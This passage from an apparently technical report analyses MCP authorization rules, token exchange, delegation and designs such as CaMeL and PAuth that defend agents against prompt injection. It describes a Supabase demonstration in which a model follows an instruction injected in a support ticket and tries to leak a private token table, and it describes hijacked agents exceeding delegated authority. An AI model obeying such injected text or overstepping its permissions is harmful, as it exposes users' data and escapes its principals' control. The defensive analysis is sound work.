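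Because the old and new tokens have no lasting connection, the new one may continue to work until it expires even if the company cancels the employee's original token, so it should have a short lifetime. The authorization server should also require the MCP server to log in before an exchange, because otherwise someone who steals one token can trade it for others.

Token exchange is simplest when one company runs both services. If the API belongs to another company, that company's authorization server has to accept the exchange. If it doesn't, the user may need a second OAuth login. The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) states that there isn't yet a consistent way to record, across different types of token, that an agent is acting for a user, and proposes one.

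### What the MCP revisions require

MCP's authorization rules have changed considerably since they first appeared in March 2025. The authorization changes in June (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and November (Model Context Protocol, 2025) mostly add ways to limit tokens and identify programs.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 2025-03-26 | First rules, based on OAuth 2.1. Clients must use PKCE. There is no explicit rule that a token must be for one server |
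| 2025-06-18 | MCP servers check tokens, and authorization servers issue them. Clients must name the server a token is for |
| 2025-11-25 | Clients can ask for extra scopes when a call needs them. A client can identify itself by a web address that describes it |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients must check who issued a login response, if it says. Clients can't reuse credentials at a different authorization server. The protocol deprecates dynamic registration and removes sessions |

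The issuer check defends against a "mix-up" attack, in which an attacker who controls one of a client's several authorization servers tries to make the client send it a one-time code issued by an honest server. To prevent this, the client records which server it expects before it sends the user to log in. The response can include the issuer's identity, and the client must check that it exactly matches the recorded one before using the code.

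This protection is still incomplete because the revision only recommends that authorization servers include their identity in responses. The client must reject a response without the identity if the server advertised that it would include it, but otherwise proceeds without the check. A future revision of Model Context Protocol is expected to make the identity mandatory.

Removing sessions from the Model Context Protocol makes only a limited difference. The protocol's March 2025 rules already required a token with every request, even within a session, but some servers relied on an earlier login and skipped the check. The current revision has no protocol session in which to store that login, but a developer can still make the same mistake with saved data.

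Asking for scopes gradually can let an agent's permissions accumulate. When a call needs a new permission, the client asks for it along with those it requested before. An agent that reads files all week and writes one on Friday may keep write access afterwards. The rules cover how to add scopes, but a company that wants to reduce them again needs short-lived grants or regular reviews.

### Central control for companies

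Under the ordinary rules, each employee connects to each server separately. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that lets a company decide centrally which servers each employee may use. An employee signs in once through the company's identity provider, the system that handles logins for work accounts. The provider checks whether the employee may use a given MCP server. If so, it issues a signed statement, which the client exchanges for an access token at that server's authorization server. The employee never sees a consent page for the server.

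According to Model Context Protocol, this also makes it harder to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Administrators get one place to grant access, remove it and see who has it.

InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) stresses that the protocol's centralised auth extension controls who may connect and with what scope, but doesn't check individual calls afterwards. An agent acting for an employee who has permission to delete volumes can still delete the wrong one.

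Some details deserve a closer look before a company relies on the extension:

- The documentation says that removing an employee's access takes effect immediately in all clients. But the identity provider takes no part in calls once the client has an access token, so an existing token may work until it expires.
- Servers connect automatically at first login. This is convenient, but it may give one agent a combination of private data, outsiders' text and ways to send data out that nobody chose deliberately.
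- A server can match an employee to an older account by email address. The identity provider signs the address, which is much safer than ServiceNow's unsigned match, but the server still has to verify the signature and the issuer.

### Requirements and deployed servers

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a server without any login can comply fully. The protocol strongly recommends authorization for servers that handle users' data. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate directly with the host follow different rules and take their credentials from the machine's settings. Readers can therefore tell little about a server's permissions from the label "MCP-compliant" unless the vendor also states which authorization rules the server follows.

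Zhou and colleagues measured login flaws that show deployed servers fall well short of the rules. They published their results before the current revision of the rules, so the results don't show whether its new checks help.

Software also takes time to adopt new rules. On the day of the July 2026 release, Anthropic said it was still rolling out support across its own products. In the guide to the enterprise extension, clients are still instructed to declare support in an opening handshake that the current revision has removed. Railway's authorization server supports dynamic registration, which the revision deprecates but still allows.

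Some rules constrain only the clients that follow them. For example, clients must use PKCE and refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't support it. This protects users of well-written clients, but an attacker's client can ignore the rule. The authorization server therefore has to require PKCE itself, which most of the OAuth servers Zhou and colleagues tested didn't do.

### What full compliance leaves uncovered

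Dantuluri and Sundi imagine that everyone follows MCP's rules but an attacker completely controls the model's output. They consider a system well governed only if the agent still couldn't exceed its delegated authority. This standard is demanding, but sensible for any operation where a single failure is unacceptable.

Of the four threats tested, the current authorization rules give partial protection against one: stolen tokens. A token for one MCP server doesn't work at another, but a thief can still use it at the server it was issued for, because nothing ties the token to the program that received it. The rules don't prevent an agent from misusing its authority for an attacker, using permissions its task doesn't need, or passing too much authority to a second agent.

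The main gap is that MCP does not require permissions to narrow when one agent delegates to another. For example, an agent with access to eight environments can ask a second agent to check one log without limiting the second agent's permissions to that log.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a small broker program that gives each agent a token for its own part of the task. When an agent passes work to another, the broker issues a new token that can only be narrower than the first and that works only for the receiving agent. The broker checks every tool call without consulting a model.

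With narrower credentials, an attacker who controlled a second agent could reach an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions across 2,000 random scenarios. With one shared token, the attacker could reach all 8,100. The test partly guarantees this contrast, because 1.5 is the size of the average task and the shared token covers everything by definition. More usefully, the agent's reach didn't grow with the size of the system. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is no reason to avoid this design.

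The test didn't include a live model, so it doesn't show how often real agents would fail because their tokens were too narrow. Somebody also has to define each task's permissions correctly. If a task includes deleting one volume, a hijacked agent can still delete that volume at the wrong time. An attacker who steals both an agent's identity and its token can use the token, but only for the actions it permits.

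### Tracking where data came from

Narrow tokens don't help when each call is permitted but the combination isn't. Some designs therefore label data and block forbidden flows.

In the Supabase demonstration, such a design would work roughly as follows. The software labels the customer's ticket as untrusted, the table of access tokens as private, and the ticket's message thread as visible to outsiders. The model reads the ticket, follows the injected instruction and tries to copy the table into the thread. Ordinary code outside the model compares the labels and prevents this particular leak by blocking the copy, because private data may not go where outsiders can read it.

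CaMeL, described in Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known early design. It works out a plan from the user's request, then confines the agent to that plan, so text that the agent reads later can't add steps. It also attaches permissions to each piece of data. In the paper's tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of injection attacks, with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Seven percentage points seems a small loss for an agent that handles private data, but it would be annoying in a general assistant.

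FIDES, also from 2025, attaches labels for secrecy and trustworthiness and carries them through the agent's work. Dantuluri and Sundi describe several successors from 2026 that take different approaches:

- FORGE keeps the rules separate from the agent's reasoning and checks them at every decision that could break one.
- PAuth ties permission to the task the user described. The service can check that an input, such as an account number, came from that task and not from injected text.
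- Untrusted Content Masking hides the untrusted parts of a web page, so the model never processes them. Its developers acknowledge that misleading data in the trusted parts can still steer the agent.

PAuth would suit the fraudulent invoice case described earlier because the new account number came from an outsider's document. FORGE could also stop the payment if someone had written a rule about where account numbers may come from.

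All of these designs depend on accurate labels or rules. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the software can't reliably supply facts such as the purpose of a call, a policy either blocks too much or relies on the model it is supposed to control. Useful work also crosses the boundaries these designs set. For example, a support agent has to use an order number from an untrusted ticket to search private records. A rule against all such flows would prevent this work, so somebody has to define exceptions, and attackers will look for them.

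Filters that try to recognise injected text are easier to add, but an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Surapani and colleagues reasonably treat filters as a supplement to firm limits. They also argue that tests should report wrongly blocked calls, delays and the number of approvals, as well as stopped attacks. Without those figures, a buyer can't tell whether a design stops attacks only by blocking nearly everything.

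### Should the protocol supply the permissions?

Dantuluri and Sundi's findings, like Pan and Hou's complaint that MCP treats every tool as a black box, suggest that the protocol should do more. Leaving permissions to implementers has worked poorly. Most official REST-backed servers are bare wrappers, and many remote ones have no login. A common format for permissions would also let a company apply one policy to every server. Model Context Protocol makes a similar argument for its enterprise extension, saying that without a standard for sharing logins, everyone invents their own solution.

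The case for leaving permissions to implementers is that only the service can interpret its own data. A protocol can't define what "may refund this order" means at a shop or who may read a medical record at a hospital. Token Exchange also lets each service define its own scopes. A compulsory permission system would also burden harmless local servers, and developers might satisfy it with a single scope that grants access to everything.

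Dividing the work between the protocol and the services seems better than leaving it all to either. The protocol should carry the facts every service needs, such as the user, the agent, the chain of delegation and the intended audience. Each service should then decide what those facts permit. MCP is moving this way with audience and issuer checks, but it still lacks a delegation chain and a rule that permissions must narrow. Until it has both, a reviewer can treat MCP compliance as evidence of how a server handles logins, but not of what an agent may do afterwards.

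### MCP server or command line?

People also disagree about whether agents should use a purpose-built MCP server or the same API and command line as everyone else. Railway recommends both. After the PocketOS incident, Abdelwahab wrote that agents should use tools designed for them, not a raw API with a token from a configuration file. But in its login guide, Railway tells agents working in a user's terminal to use the command line, because it is the shortest path and the user controls the browser login.

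Railway's remote MCP server has security advantages over the command-line login. The user logs in through a browser, chooses which workspaces or projects to share, and doesn't need to store a token in a file. The access tokens are short-lived, and a reviewer can inspect the fixed list of tools. The command-line login saves a session on the machine, where an agent with access to the user's files may be able to read it.

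Supporters of the command line can argue that coding agents can already use it and often need a terminal anyway. Using it also avoids adding another program that somebody has to review and update. Safeguards in the API, such as the soft deletes Railway now uses, apply however an agent connects. An MCP server also doesn't necessarily give an agent narrower access. The community Railway server uses a token for the whole account, while a script with a project token can reach only one environment.

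For an agent without a terminal, such as an office assistant, the official MCP server with OAuth is the better choice. For a coding agent, the MCP server improves safety only if the company also removes the broader credentials from the machine. Suppose the employee in the example company shares one project with the agent through Railway's MCP server but leaves an account token in a file on the laptop. The MCP connection reaches only two environments, but the agent can use the token to reach all 24.
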